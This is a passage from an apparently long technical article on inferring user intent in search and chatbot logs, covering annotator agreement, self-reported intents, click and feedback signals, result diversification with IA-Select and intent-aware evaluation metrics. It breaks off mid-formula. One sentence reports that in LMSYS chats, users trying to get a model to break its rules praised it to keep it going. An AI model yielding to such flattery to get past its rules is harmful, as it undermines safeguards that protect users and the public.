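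where r is a reply's average score, s is its standard deviation, and Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution. But doubling every r and every s leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so comparisons alone can't fix the size of the variances. Fang and colleagues solved this by adding a rough rating of each reply, such as bad, normal or good. Their models then picked the better reply more often, although the ratings came from other AI models and may have helped simply by adding information. Developers who are collecting preferences anyway could ask annotators for a rating of each reply along with the comparison.

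In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned seven models using toxicity ratings from 1,095 people in the US and Germany. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 0.242 on their scale. Averaging the ratings did almost as well (0.229), even though an average hides disagreement. The reduction was smaller with majority labels (0.158), one rater's score per reply (0.146), or only replies on which all raters agreed (0.039). Much of the benefit may therefore come from using everyone's ratings, whether or not the training data preserves their disagreement. Intent labels can't be averaged, because nothing lies halfway between "advice" and "process", so vote shares are the nearest equivalent.

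Vote shares can also differ from the intent distribution, P(i|q). Suppose 60% of people who type a request want advice and 40% want instructions. If all five annotators know this and choose the more likely intent, the vote will be 5–0. A vote can therefore be unanimous even when a large minority of users want something else. Annotators may also split only because the guidelines were vague.

### Labelling chat logs

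For chat logs, the trial should include a random sample of requests, plus others picked to cover the rare categories. Annotators will need exclusion rules for the pairs of labels they confuse, such as advice and instructions. As with search queries, they also need an "unclear" label and one for requests with several aims. It helps to decide in advance how much of the conversation they can see. Later messages, like clicks in a search log, often reveal what the person wanted, but a chatbot won't have them when it writes its reply. Annotators could label each request without the later messages and then again with them, and the difference would show how much the chatbot has to guess.

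Developers should measure agreement before anyone discusses the labels, and report it for each category. A simple measure is 2a / (2a + d), where a is the number of requests that both annotators put in the category and d is the number that only one of them did. In the earlier kappa example, where two annotators agreed on 84 of 100 requests, this gives 0.91 for "informational" and 0.20 for "other". After any discussion, a new annotator who has only the written guidelines should label some fresh requests. Running the same language model several times can't replace the new annotator, because every run is likely to misread the guidelines in the same way.

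The dataset should keep each annotator's first label, any later change and the reason for it, alongside the majority label. All this takes a lot of time. Labeling 1,000 short questions took the five assessors a combined 250 to 350 hours, or 15 to 21 minutes per question, and conversations take longer to read. Most developers will be able to collect several votes only on a sample, so they should prioritize the requests they use for testing and the categories that people confuse most.

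## Checking labels against what the user meant

Annotators can agree on what a user wanted and all be wrong, but few studies of search queries have asked the users.

### Asking searchers to label their own queries

Verberne and colleagues compared searchers' own labels for their queries with labels from other people. A browser plug-in recorded the Google queries of 11 academics. When they chose, the academics filled in a form about what they had typed in the previous 48 hours, leaving out anything they wanted to keep private. They labelled 605 queries this way. Four members of the research team then filled in the same form, with at least two assessing each query. The table gives the average kappa between two assessors (reliability) and between an assessor and the searcher (validity).

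| Facet | Two assessors | Assessor and searcher |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity to place | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| Topic | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| Sensitivity to time | 0.48 | 0.14 |
| Form of result (text, image, video, map) | 0.41 | 0.22 |
| Broder's classes | 0.29 | 0.09 |
| Specificity | 0.26 | 0.05 |
| Need for an authoritative source | 0.05 | 0.10 |

The assessors matched the searchers far better on topic than on time sensitivity, but a reader who saw only the first column would probably trust both labels about equally.

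If the assessors had made independent mistakes, they would have agreed only as far as both could detect the searcher's intent, and the kappa between them would have been roughly the product of their kappas with the searcher. For time sensitivity, that product is 0.14 × 0.14, or about 0.02, but the actual kappa was 0.48. The product rule is exact only for yes-or-no labels used in equal proportions, but the gap here is very large. The assessors must have shared something that the searchers lacked, most likely assumptions about what such queries usually mean.

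The queries offered few other clues to what searchers wanted. Sappelli and colleagues, who collected the searchers' labels, found no word such as "image" or "picture" in any of the 33 queries from people who wanted images. Length didn't help identify highly specific queries either, as more than half of them had only one or two words. Place names were a better clue to location sensitivity, which searchers rated as high for 36 of the 72 queries that named a place.

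Assessors may have been right about three quarters of the time despite the very low score for Broder's classes, because 546 of the 646 classes that searchers chose were informational. If the assessors used the classes in the same proportions, chance alone would produce about 73% agreement, and kappas of 0.29 and 0.09 would mean agreement on roughly 81% and 75% of queries. Even so, the assessors may have been almost useless at identifying searchers who wanted a particular site or a transaction. Verberne and colleagues concluded that Broder had been right to call inferring intent a wild guess.

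The sample was small, and the academics mostly searched for topics in computing and science. They contributed very unequal numbers of queries (mean 55, standard deviation 73), so one or two people's habits could have shaped the results. Standard kappa counts a one-step difference on a four-point scale as complete disagreement, which may have lowered the scores for specificity and the three kinds of sensitivity.

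High agreement between assessors and low agreement with searchers would also occur if the assessors were right and the searchers had filled in the form badly.

### When searchers mislabel their own queries

Lewandowski, Drechsler and von Mach (2012), in *Deriving Query Intents from Web Search Engine Queries*, found evidence that searchers sometimes get their own queries wrong. Two crowd workers labelled each of 49,919 queries from T-Online, a German web portal that showed Google's results. They could label a query as navigational, transactional, commercial, local or any combination of these, and a query with none of these labels counted as informational. For about a week, T-Online also invited people who typed one of the same queries to answer a short survey about what they wanted, and 549 did.

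Only 11% of the surveyed queries got identical labels from the crowd and the searcher. This is a strict test, because a difference on any one class counts as a failure. The results for single classes are more informative:

| Class | Searcher chose it | Both workers chose it | At least one worker chose it | Crowd and searcher matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigational | 35% | 68% | 80% | 45% |
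| Transactional | 78% | 31% | 65% | 62% |
| Commercial | 31% | 25% | 45% | 60% |
| Local | 7% | 4% | 9% | 85% |

The 85% match for local queries looks good only because the label was rare. Workers who never used the local label would have matched 93% of the searchers.

Many of the searchers' answers were implausible, so the mismatches may not all be the crowd's fault. Some people typed an address such as "facebook.com" but did not say that they wanted a site they already knew. Others, when asked to describe the perfect result, wrote about their searching in general. Lewandowski and colleagues flagged at least one such problem in about three quarters of the answers, and even without the check on the written descriptions, only 260 of the 549 passed. Among those 260, the share of navigational queries rose to 56%, much closer to the crowd's 63%. Some of this closer agreement was inevitable, because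 the checks removed people whose answers clashed with how their queries looked to an outsider.

Some of these searchers were probably careless. Others may have known what they wanted but had to choose between overlapping categories. The survey counted visiting a site to chat, bank or play a game as transactional, so someone going to Facebook could truthfully tick "communicate with other participants" while both crowd workers called the query navigational. This overlap may explain much of the 78%.

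Lee, Liu and Cho (2005), in *Automatic Identification of User Goals in Web Search*, had the same difficulty when they tested a questionnaire. They taught four people the difference between navigational and informational queries, asked them to classify 50, and then interviewed them. People with the same intention sometimes chose different classes. Someone who searches for a researcher's name, for example, may want both the homepage and some news articles. That search is navigational if the criterion is having a site in mind, but informational if it is planning to visit several. Lee and colleagues therefore asked people to choose from three plain descriptions of what a person might do next instead, and assigned the classes themselves.

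Self-reports are still the best evidence of what someone wanted, if the question is about the person's aim and not the researcher's category. Verberne's searchers were better prepared to label their queries than T-Online's, because they were academics who had read an explanation of each facet and practised on three example queries. But nobody checked their labels, so some of their disagreement with the assessors could come from their own errors.

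### Inferring intent from clicks

Inferring intent from clicks avoids the problem of categories because searchers don't have to describe what they want. Lee and colleagues reasoned that people with a navigational aim will mostly click the same result, while people with an informational aim will click a wider range of results. In their data, 88% of the clicks for "pubmed" went to one page, whereas clicks for "hidden markov model" were much more scattered.

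To test the idea, the researchers asked 28 computer science students at UCLA what they would most likely want from each of the department's 50 most popular queries. A simple rule, which called a query navigational if most clicks went to a single result, matched the students' majority view on 25 of 30 queries (83%). Accuracy rose to 90% when the rule also included whether web links with the same text as the query mostly pointed to one page.

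That test left out the difficult cases, though. The students had no clear majority on 23 of the 50 queries, and 17 of those were names of people or software. Lee and colleagues dropped all such names, leaving 30 queries. The students had split evenly on "Alan Kay", the name of a computer scientist, between wanting a homepage and wanting to read about his work, so any method that gives each query one label would have been wrong about at least half of them.

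Lewandowski and colleagues had far more data, with clicks for 24,807 of their queries. Among queries where the first result drew at least 90% of the clicks, both crowd workers had labelled 80.55% navigational, and neither had labelled the query navigational in only 4.55% of cases. This is better evidence than agreement between two annotators, because the clicks came from the searchers and the labels from strangers, who are less likely to make the same mistakes. However, some people click the first result simply because it is first. A 90% cutoff would also miss many navigational queries, since the first result drew only 60% of the clicks on average for queries that both workers had labelled navigational.

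Clicks on ads were a weaker sign of commercial intent. Among queries where ads drew at least 60% of the clicks, both workers had labelled 52% commercial. That share fell again once ads drew more than 70%.

Pooled clicks can show what people who type a query usually want, so they are a good source for the intent distribution, P(i|q). They are much less informative about what the person typing it now wants. Pooling also requires a query that many people have typed. In six months, Lee's department sent Google 147,744 different queries, an average of 1.6 times each, and Lewandowski and colleagues lost half their sample by requiring 100 clicks per query.

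### What replaces the click in a chat

Chatbot users usually have no list of results to choose from, and two people rarely type the same long message, so developers couldn't pool clicks in the same way even if there were any. They have other signals, but several of these reveal whether the user was happy and not what the user wanted:

| Signal | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Intent stated before or just after asking | Intent | The user may be unsure or misunderstand the options |
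| Intent reported days later | Intent | Memory, and the choice of which chats to report |
| Follow-up that corrects the reply or adds a condition | Part of the original intent | The condition may be new |
| Same request in different words | Dissatisfaction, with a hint of the intent | The new wording may be no clearer |
| Rating, praise or complaint without detail | Satisfaction | Gives no reason |
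| End of the conversation | Neither, reliably | The user may have finished or given up |

#### Users' own accounts

In *On the Prospects of Dynamic LLM Conversations in Software Development*, Wittig, Mailach and colleagues (2026) studied computer science students who used a GPT-4 chatbot during a four-month web project. The students had to choose an intention, such as generating code or debugging, before the first message of each conversation. Two of the researchers later labelled the messages in 135 conversations. About 25% of the first messages did not fit the student's stated intention, and every message fit in only 38.52% of conversations. Conversations that drifted usually did so at the second message.

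Agreement on about three quarters of first messages is much better than the search results would suggest. If the researchers used the categories in roughly the same proportions as the students, kappa would be around 0.65, compared with 0.09 for Broder's classes. The setting probably helped, because the students were all working on similar projects and a chat message usually contains more detail than a query. But the mismatch varied a lot by category. It was 11% for debugging conversations and 37% for code generation conversations, where many of the messages were questions about the programming language.

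Wittig and colleagues suggest that early-career developers may struggle to decide in advance what they want. That is plausible, but a student may ask how a language feature works in order to get code written. In that case, the stated intention was right and the researchers labelled only the immediate step. The drift at the second message is easier to interpret. By then the student has read a reply and may need to understand it, so the intent stated at the start shouldn't be used to label the whole conversation.

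In *User Intent Recognition and Satisfaction with Large Language Models* (Bodonhelyi, Yang and colleagues, 2024), each participant continued ten supplied conversations, and a model sorted each new message into one of 24 intents. The participant then accepted the label or chose another. By this measure, GPT-4 Turbo was right 89.64% of the time and GPT-3.5 Turbo 75.28%. Both figures probably overstate how often the labels matched what users meant, because people tend to accept a reasonable label that is already on the screen. The participants were also continuing someone else's conversation, so they may not have had a strong aim of their own. Asking them to choose an intent before they saw the model's label would have been a harder test. Even with the easier test, GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy on the "learning support" intent was 0%, though few messages had that intent.

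*A User-Centric Multi-Intent Benchmark for Evaluating Large Language Models* draws on 1,846 usable cases from 712 people in 23 countries, who submitted past conversations with chatbots and said what they had wanted from each. One person labeled "Explain photosynthesis as if I am 9 years old" as seeking creativity. Most annotators would probably have called it a factual question or a request for help with learning. Perhaps the person already knew the science and wanted a fresh way to explain it, or perhaps none of the six options fitted well. Participants could write in their own category, but nobody made a valid proposal, possibly just because choosing the nearest option was easier.

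The data are public, so a developer could hide the participants' choices, have annotators or a model label the same conversations, and calculate kappa between the labels and the choices. General surveys can't support this test. *Understanding User Experience in Large Language Model Interactions* (2024), for example, asked people which intents they had ever had and how satisfied they were with each, so its answers can't be matched to particular requests.

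Large studies of chat logs have mostly had to rely on labels that did not come from the users themselves. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) used a language model to label intents in real conversations. It adapted its instructions from an earlier study, in which GPT-4 had reached a kappa of 0.57 with the consensus of human annotators. That figure measures how closely GPT-4 matched the annotators, who might have shared the wrong assumptions of Verberne's assessors.

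A model's labels could in principle be closer to what the user meant than human annotators' labels are. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared the emotion labels people gave their own writing with labels from human annotators and language models. Both annotators and models had significant limitations, but the models matched the writers' own labels better in nearly every comparison. This may not hold for intent labels. Still, it means that a model's disagreement with annotators isn't enough to show that the model is wrong.

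#### Follow-up messages

A follow-up can reveal what the first message left out. *Using LLMs to Investigate Correlations of Conversational Follow-up Queries with User Satisfaction* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2024) examines follow-ups to Naver Cue:, a Korean conversational search engine. In one example, a user asks which type of dishwasher newlyweds prefer, and the engine recommends a capacity of 12 place settings. The user then asks for the product name. An annotator who saw only the first message could easily have missed that the user wanted a specific model to buy.

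In other follow-ups, users ask about something the reply introduced. After the engine mentioned drinking whiskey "on the rocks", one user asked what the phrase meant. That user had not wanted a definition at the start, so it would be a mistake to relabel the first message based on the second.

Kim and colleagues identified seven motives for continuing a conversation and 11 kinds of action in 250 exchanges from a lab study. They then used GPT-4, which was a little over 70% accurate in tests, to apply these categories to 2,061 exchanges from real use. Satisfaction was lower when users restated what they were looking for, excluded or replaced a condition, or criticised the reply. It was not notably lower when they asked for additional information, so a developer shouldn't count every follow-up as a failure.

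Eight trained evaluators, not the users, gave the satisfaction scores, so the study compares one outside reading of the conversation with another. Kim and colleagues also removed 239 of the original 2,300 exchanges because the evaluators could not infer the intent or thought the engine had failed completely. A misread intent was most likely in these exchanges.

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, looked for user feedback in two public collections of chats, LMSYS and WildChat. They found it in 43 of 74 second user messages in LMSYS and 30 of 34 in WildChat, and most of it was negative. Annotators agreed fairly well on whether a message contained feedback (kappa = 0.70) and a little less well on which kind (0.60). When GPT-4o-mini labelled whole conversations, it caught only 36% of the feedback, so a developer who relied on a similar detector would miss most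 of it.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, tested how much these corrections add. They asked models to improve replies from real chats, with and without the user's later feedback. Gemini 3 Flash fixed the user's complaint in 70% of cases without the feedback and 89% with it. The much smaller Qwen3-8B did so in 26% and 53%. A model will naturally fix more problems when someone points them out. But in many of the 30% of cases where Gemini 3 Flash failed without feedback, the request may not have contained enough information to show what the user wanted.

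A model judge then compared the two improved replies without seeing the feedback. When only the reply written with feedback had fixed the complaint, the judge preferred it 34% of the time for Gemini and 54% for Qwen. The figures for real chats are all approximate, because another model decided whether each complaint had been fixed, and its decisions agreed only weakly with a human check (kappa = 0.24). But they fit the pattern in the search studies, where a judge who sees only the request can confidently prefer something the person didn't want.

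A user's correction doesn't always apply to other people who make the same request. Don-Yehiya and colleagues mention a user who asks for a pasta recipe and later says that it should be vegan. The correction is strong evidence of what that user wanted, but very weak evidence of what others asking for a pasta recipe want. Their filter kept only 47.9% of the corrections as relevant to everyone who might make the same request. A developer estimating P(i|q) should count the vegan user as one person with that intent, not as proof that everyone else's label was wrong.

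#### Ratings and praise

A developer can't tell from a low rating whether the chatbot misread the request or understood it and gave a bad answer. A high rating doesn't show that the chatbot understood the request either, because the user may be pleased with a reply that happened to be useful for some other reason. Ratings also don't measure satisfaction very precisely. In *Understand User Opinions of Large Language Models* (2025), users' explicit ratings correlated only weakly with the feelings they expressed in interviews.

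Praise can be misleading. Liu and colleagues found that in LMSYS the messages that led to praise were of lower quality than a random sample. Many came from people trying to get a model to break its rules, who praised it to encourage it to continue. Outsiders can't easily judge success either. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, two annotators judged whether chatbots had completed users' tasks, and their agreement was low (kappa = 0.25).

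### Running a validity check

A developer could start by asking a small random sample of users what they want, just after they send a message and before the reply can change their minds. Users shouldn't see the model's guess before they answer. The question should be in everyday language, such as "What will you use the answer for?", and let people answer in their own words. Researchers can sort the answers into categories afterwards.

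Annotators and the model would then label the same messages without seeing the users' answers. If the annotators agree with one another much more than they agree with the users, adding more annotators of the same kind won't help. The guidelines may contain a wrong assumption, or the message may not show the intent, in which case the label should be "unclear".

Asking some users the same question twice, a little while apart, also shows how consistent they are. If their two sets of answers have a kappa of 0.64 and the mistakes in each set are independent, even a perfect annotator would reach a kappa of only about 0.8 against either set, since 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Without this check, a developer might blame the annotators for the users' inconsistency.

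The sample has to be fairly large to measure rare intents, since an intent behind 5% of messages will appear only about 50 times in 1,000 answers. Surveying only users whose messages the model has put in a rare category would take less effort, but it would leave out everyone whose rare intent the model failed to detect. Some people will also decline to answer, especially about private matters, as Broder found with sexual queries in his pop-up survey. Follow-up corrections can cover some of these users, but only those who bother to complain and explain why.

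## Serving search queries that have several possible intents

When people type the same query for different reasons, a search engine has to choose results without knowing which reason a given user has. It can show results for the most common intent, ask the user, or mix results for several intents, which researchers call *diversification*.

### Ambiguous, underspecified and multi-intent queries

The survey *Search Result Diversification* (Santos, Macdonald and Ounis, 2015) gives "bond" as an example of an ambiguous query, because it could mean a debt security, a string quartet or the fictional spy. Its example of an underspecified query is "james bond", because the user might want books, films or games. The query "james bond books" is neither ambiguous nor underspecified.

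Both terms describe the words of a query, while "multi-intent" means that the people who type it want different things. *Click Patterns* (Duan, Kıcıman and Zhai, 2012) grouped searchers by the results they clicked. For the query "honda parts", about 70% of searchers spread their clicks over several parts shops, while 24% went mostly to Honda's own store. A query can be ambiguous without being multi-intent. If everyone who types "bond" wants the spy, the engine can safely ignore the other meanings.

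The kind of query affects what else belongs on the page. Clarke, Craswell and Soboroff, in *Overview of the TREC 2009 Web Track*, describe a shared test in which research groups competed to diversify results for 50 queries. The organisers assumed that someone who types "the current" to find a Minnesota radio programme has no use for a New Jersey newspaper of the same name. Someone who types "volvo" to find car reviews, however, might also want a dealer.

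Click totals can hide this difference. Duan and colleagues found that clicks were spread across results to about the same degree for "wedding dresses" and "auto rent". But most people looking for wedding dresses clicked all the top results, whereas people renting a car each tended to click one company's site. The dress shoppers shared an aim that required several pages, while the car renters had different aims that each required one page.

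### How common they are

Santos and colleagues estimate that around 16% of queries are ambiguous, a figure they found in three separate studies. The studies counted different things, so their agreement is weaker evidence for the figure than it seems.

In *Identification of Ambiguous Queries in Web Search*, Song, Luo and colleagues had people label queries on a scale from ambiguous to specific, then trained a classifier on the labels. It classified about 87% of the labelled queries correctly and marked about 16% of the queries in a search log as ambiguous. If it also misclassified about 13% of the log, the true share could be anywhere from 3%, if every error was a specific query marked as ambiguous, to 29%, if every error was an ambiguous query marked as specific.

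In *Ambiguous queries*, Sanderson (2008) looked for queries that exactly matched a term with several meanings in Wikipedia or the dictionary WordNet. According to the 2015 survey, these made up just over 16% of the sample. This method counts every recorded meaning, including ones that no searcher has in mind.

In *Multiple Approaches to Analysing Query Diversity* (2009), Clough, Sanderson and colleagues searched 14.9 million log entries from one month of Microsoft's Live Search for two signs that a query needed varied results. One was high click entropy. Click entropy is zero when everyone clicks the same result and rises as clicks spread out. The other was rewording, where someone typed a query and, within a minute, typed another that shared a word with it.

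Researchers estimated that between 9.5% and 16.2% of queries would benefit from diversification, depending on how often a query had to appear or be reworded before they counted it. They considered this whole range a lower bound. At most 2.4% of queries showed both signs of needing diversification, which suggests that either sign alone misses many of these queries.

Clough and colleagues also found that the number of meanings a word has barely correlates with how widely people's clicks spread (−0.02 for WordNet and 0.07 for Wikipedia). "Bank", a textbook example of ambiguity, had an entropy of only 1.68, well below the cutoff of 3 for a high score. The length of a term's Wikipedia article correlated slightly better, at 0.23. People may want varied results because a topic is broad, even when its name has only one meaning.

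Duan and colleagues counted queries whose users fell into more than one click pattern and got much higher figures, 37% for a random sample of 5,000 queries and 71% for the 5,000 most popular. Popular queries probably attract a wider range of people, but they also have more clicks, which makes a second pattern easier to detect. The number of patterns also depends on how similar two people's clicks must be to count as the same pattern.

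A developer who wants to treat unclear queries differently must also recognise them. Duan and colleagues tested a classifier on 150 queries labelled by annotators. With click patterns as an input, it was right 81% of the time but found only 21% of the ambiguous queries. Its error rates imply that about 80% of the queries were clear, so labelling every query "clear" would have been nearly as accurate.

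Chat messages are longer than search queries, but they can still omit details. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) cites a study in which annotators had to convey complete instructions through a chat interface but did so only 34% of the time. This figure is not directly comparable with the search figures, since some of the missing details may not have affected the reply.

### Why ranking by relevance is not enough

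In *Ambiguous requests* (2007), Spärck-Jones, Robertson and Sanderson objected that retrieval experiments had assumed each request represents a single information need, which the system only has to identify and meet. They wrote that experience with search engines showed this was far from true, and that it raised new problems for the theory, design and evaluation of retrieval systems.

The usual rule for ranking, the probability ranking principle, can serve ambiguous queries poorly because it judges each document separately. It lists documents in order of how likely each is to be relevant. Suppose 60% of people who type "java" want the programming language and 40% want the island (invented figures), and the engine has ten excellent pages on each. Every programming page has a 0.6 chance of being relevant and every island page has a 0.4 chance, so the engine fills the first ten places with programming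 pages, and 40% of users find nothing useful. The engine has estimated every page's relevance correctly, but nine of the ten pages add almost nothing because they serve people whom the first result has already satisfied.

### Choosing a set of results

Agrawal and colleagues proposed judging the results as a set. Their goal was to maximise the probability that an average user finds at least one useful result among the first k. With i for an intent and S for the set of results, this probability is

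P(S|q) = Σᵢ P(i|q) · (1 − Π_d (1 − V(d|q, i)))

where V(d|q, i) is the probability that document d satisfies someone who typed q with intent i. The product Π runs over all the documents in S and gives the probability that every one of them fails this person. Subtracting it from 1 gives the probability that at least one succeeds, and the sum averages this over the intents. For example, two documents that each satisfy half the people with some intent would together satisfy 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 75% of them.

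Dividing the results in proportion to P(i|q) can give a common intent more results than are useful, even though it might seem fairer. In the "Flash" example, where 60% of users mean the technology, six of the ten results would be about Adobe's Flash player. As Agrawal and colleagues point out, an engine that has already listed the official Adobe site has little reason to add five more results about the player.

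Each extra page for the same intent helps far fewer users, as an example with invented numbers shows. If the official site satisfies 90% of the technology group, only 6% of all users are still looking for something about the player. A second page that is just as good would satisfy 90% of those, or 5.4% of all users. An equally good page for an intent held by 10% of users would satisfy 9% of all users, so it should come next.

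Conversely, if none of the pages for the main intent is very good, the formula can give that intent more than its proportional share of places and leave out a minor intent.

### How IA-Select builds the list

Finding the best possible set can take far too long. There are about 10 billion ways to choose ten results from fifty, and the general problem is NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows a method that solves every case quickly. Agrawal and colleagues therefore used a greedy algorithm, IA-Select, which adds one document at a time:

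1. Give each intent a weight equal to P(i|q).
2. For each remaining document, multiply its V for each intent by that intent's weight, and add up the results. This is the document's gain.
3. Add the document with the largest gain to the list.
4. Multiply each intent's weight by 1 − V for the document just added.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the list is full.

At any point, an intent's weight is the share of all users who have that intent and haven't yet found anything useful.

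In the paper's example, 70% of users have intent A and 30% have intent B. Seven documents serve only A, and they satisfy 50%, 20%, 15% and then 5% (four times) of the people who have it. Three documents serve only B, and each satisfies 33%. IA-Select has to fill five places:

| Place | Gain from best remaining A document | Gain from best remaining B document | Added | Weight of A afterwards | Weight of B afterwards |
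|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.350 | 0.099 | A | 0.350 | 0.300 |
| 2 | 0.070 | 0.099 | B | 0.350 | 0.201 |
| 3 | 0.070 | 0.066 | A | 0.280 | 0.201 |
| 4 | 0.042 | 0.066 | B | 0.280 | 0.135 |
| 5 | 0.042 | 0.044 | B | 0.280 | 0.090 |

The first document satisfies half the people with intent A, so A's weight falls from 0.7 to 0.35. That is still more than B's 0.3, but the next A document satisfies only 20% of the people with intent A, so a B document ranks second. Three of the five results serve intent B, the less common one.

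The final weights add up to 0.37, so 63% of users find something useful. Five A documents would have satisfied only 48.5%. A proportional split would give A three and a half of the five places. Rounding down to three A documents would have satisfied 62.7% of users, and rounding up to four would have satisfied 57.3%. Most of the benefit here comes from including any documents for intent B, and the exact mix matters much less.

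In this example IA-Select finds the best possible set, as it always does when each document serves only one intent. It can fall short when some documents serve several. Agrawal and colleagues give a case with two equally likely intents and three documents. One document satisfies 80% of people with either intent. Each of the other two satisfies everyone with a different one of the intents and nobody with the other. IA-Select picks the document that serves both intents first, because it satisfies 80% of users and the others satisfy 50% each. If there is room for only two documents, its selection satisfies 90% of users, while the two specialised documents together would have satisfied everyone.

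IA-Select always achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible score. The worked example also gives 63%, but that is a coincidence. The guarantee follows from diminishing returns, because a document never adds more to a long list than to a shorter version of the same list. Santos and colleagues note that no fast algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction for problems of this type unless every problem in a very large class has a fast solution.

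The guarantee applies to the score calculated from the engine's own estimates of P and V. If those estimates are badly wrong, IA-Select's list will still score close to the optimum but may serve actual users poorly.

### Estimating the intents and their probabilities

Agrawal and colleagues took their categories from a web directory and their probabilities from an automatic classifier. In their first test, IA-Select beat three commercial search engines, but it had an advantage because the researchers scored the results with the same probabilities IA-Select had used.

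For a fairer test, the researchers chose 200 queries to which the classifier had assigned at least three categories, and hired seven crowd workers for each query. The workers saw the three most likely categories, picked the one they most associated with the query, and rated results from IA-Select and one of the engines with that category in mind. The researchers used the workers' votes as the intent distribution for scoring, but IA-Select still used the classifier's probabilities.

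IA-Select still scored higher than the engine, with 0.869 against 0.860 for the first five results on a quality measure averaged over the intents. The difference is small, but it suggests diversification can help even when the probabilities are only roughly right. The workers also often disliked seeing a second page from the same site near the top, which search engines commonly showed at the time.

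The workers disagreed on the category for more than 70% of the queries, but one dissenter out of seven counts as disagreement, so the rate can be high even when most people agree. If 84% of people would choose the same category for each query, seven workers would all agree only about 30% of the time (0.84⁷ ≈ 0.30). With only seven votes, an intent held by 10% of people also has about a 48% chance of getting none, and the scoring would then treat it as if nobody had it.

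*Exploiting Query Reformulations for Web Search Result Diversification* (Santos, Macdonald and Ounis, 2010) replaced the fixed categories with the related queries that search engines suggest, such as "java development kit" for "java". Its method, xQuAD, scores each document partly on its relevance to the original query and partly on how much it adds for intents that the results list hasn't yet covered. If the suggested queries are poor, the first part of the score still favours relevant pages. *CoverageBench* (2026) describes a more laborious approach from another shared test. Competing systems proposed subtopics for each query, and assessors then grouped these into intents and voted on how likely each intent was.

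In *Constructing a Test Collection with Multi-Intent Queries*, Song, Qi and colleagues (2010) compared two ways of estimating P(i|q), the probability of intent i given query q, for 50 queries. One method counted clicks on pages that assessors had matched to each intent, and the other counted web pages that mentioned each intent. For about 80% of the queries, the correlation between the two sets of probabilities was below 0.3.

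Some of the page counts were wrong because no short search could separate one meaning from another. The two methods also measure different things. For "TREC", the Texas Real Estate Commission was about three times as common as the Text Retrieval Conference by page counts, and about a hundred times as common by clicks. Researchers publish many pages about their conference, but few people search for it.

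Song and colleagues trusted the clicks more, though matching the clicked pages to intents took their assessors 529 hours, or more than ten hours per query. If a chatbot developer asked a language model for the probabilities instead, its estimates could have the same bias as the page counts, because language models learn largely from published text.

### What the method assumes about intents and users

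The formula requires a complete list of intents, because nothing in it favors including a page for an unlisted intent. Real lists are often far from complete. Song and colleagues began with an average of 5.8 intents per query from Wikipedia, and their assessors found enough new ones to raise the average to 15.8. Even when an intent is listed, the engine may have no relevant page to show. In the TREC 2009 test, assessors found no relevant page for 18.1% of the listed intents. A chatbot has an advantage here because it can write an answer that nobody has published.

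The formula also assumes that the probabilities are known and that, among people with the same intent, one document's chance of helping someone doesn't depend on whether another document helped them. Two sites that copy the same wrong answer will fail the same people, so the second site is worth even less than the formula predicts.

The formula also assumes that one useful result is enough. That is true for the car renters, but someone comparing wedding dresses wants several good sites, and the second and third add little to the score. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that people looking for opinions on a product need several results, which would require a different objective. The formula also treats each user as having a single intent. If the person who typed "volvo" wants both reviews and a dealer, it counts that person as satisfied once they find reviews.

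Finally, the formula assumes that users look through all k results and that skipping unwanted ones takes no effort. In the worked example, someone with intent B must skip one unwanted result, which takes a second or two because search results have titles. A chatbot's reply is usually continuous text, so its user may have to read part of a paragraph to find out that it addresses a different intent.

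## Scoring a system when the intent is uncertain

A search engine that mixes results for several intents will do badly in a test based on only one of them. In the usual test at TREC, a series of shared evaluations of search systems, the organisers described what the searcher wanted, kept the details from the competing systems, and had assessors judge each page against the description. *Novelty and Diversity in Information Retrieval Evaluation* (Clarke, Kolla and colleagues, 2008) illustrates the difficulty with the query "UPS", which could come from someone tracking a parcel, buying an uninterruptible power supply or looking for the University of Puget Sound. Whether a page counts as relevant depends on details that the engine doesn't have. TREC avoided the problem by rejecting such ambiguous queries, but real search engines have to answer them.

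### Averaging over intents

Agrawal and colleagues, who devised IA-Select, also proposed a way to score the results. An evaluator scores the list separately for each intent, then averages the scores using the intents' probabilities:

M-IA = Σᵢ P(i|q) · Mᵢ

M can be any ordinary metric, and average precision is a common choice. At each relevant page, the evaluator calculates what share of the results so far is relevant, then adds up these shares and divides by the number of relevant pages that exist. If there are two relevant pages and they appear in first and third place, the score is (1/1 + 2/3) / 2, or 0.83. Intent-aware average precision (AP-IA) calculates this score for each intent.

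The weights can decide which system wins. In this invented example, system X serves intent A very well and intent B hardly at all, while system Y serves both fairly well:

| | Intent A | Intent B | Average with weights 0.7 and 0.3 | Average with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| Y | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.55 |

X wins with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, but a small error in those weights could reverse the result. The systems tie when intent A has a probability of two thirds, so Y is better if the true share is 65%. A survey would need about 750 users to distinguish 70% from two thirds with 95% confidence. The average also hides that X is nearly useless to 30% of users, which is a good reason to publish the score for each intent as well.

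### Rewarding variety

A metric weighted by intent can still give less varied results a higher score. Sakai (2013), in *Web Search Evaluation with Informational and Navigational Intents*, notes that systems that concentrate on popular intents tend to score higher on intent-aware metrics. In the earlier "java" example, 60% of users want the programming language, 40% want the island, and the engine has ten excellent pages on each. Ten programming pages score 1 for the first group and 0 for the second, so the weighted average, AP-IA, is 0.6. Alternating between the two subjects gives every user a suitable page in the first two results but scores only 0.30.

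Clarke, Kolla and colleagues introduced α-nDCG to discourage this kind of repetition. The gain from the page in place k is

G(k) = Σᵢ Jᵢ(k) · (1 − α)^cᵢ

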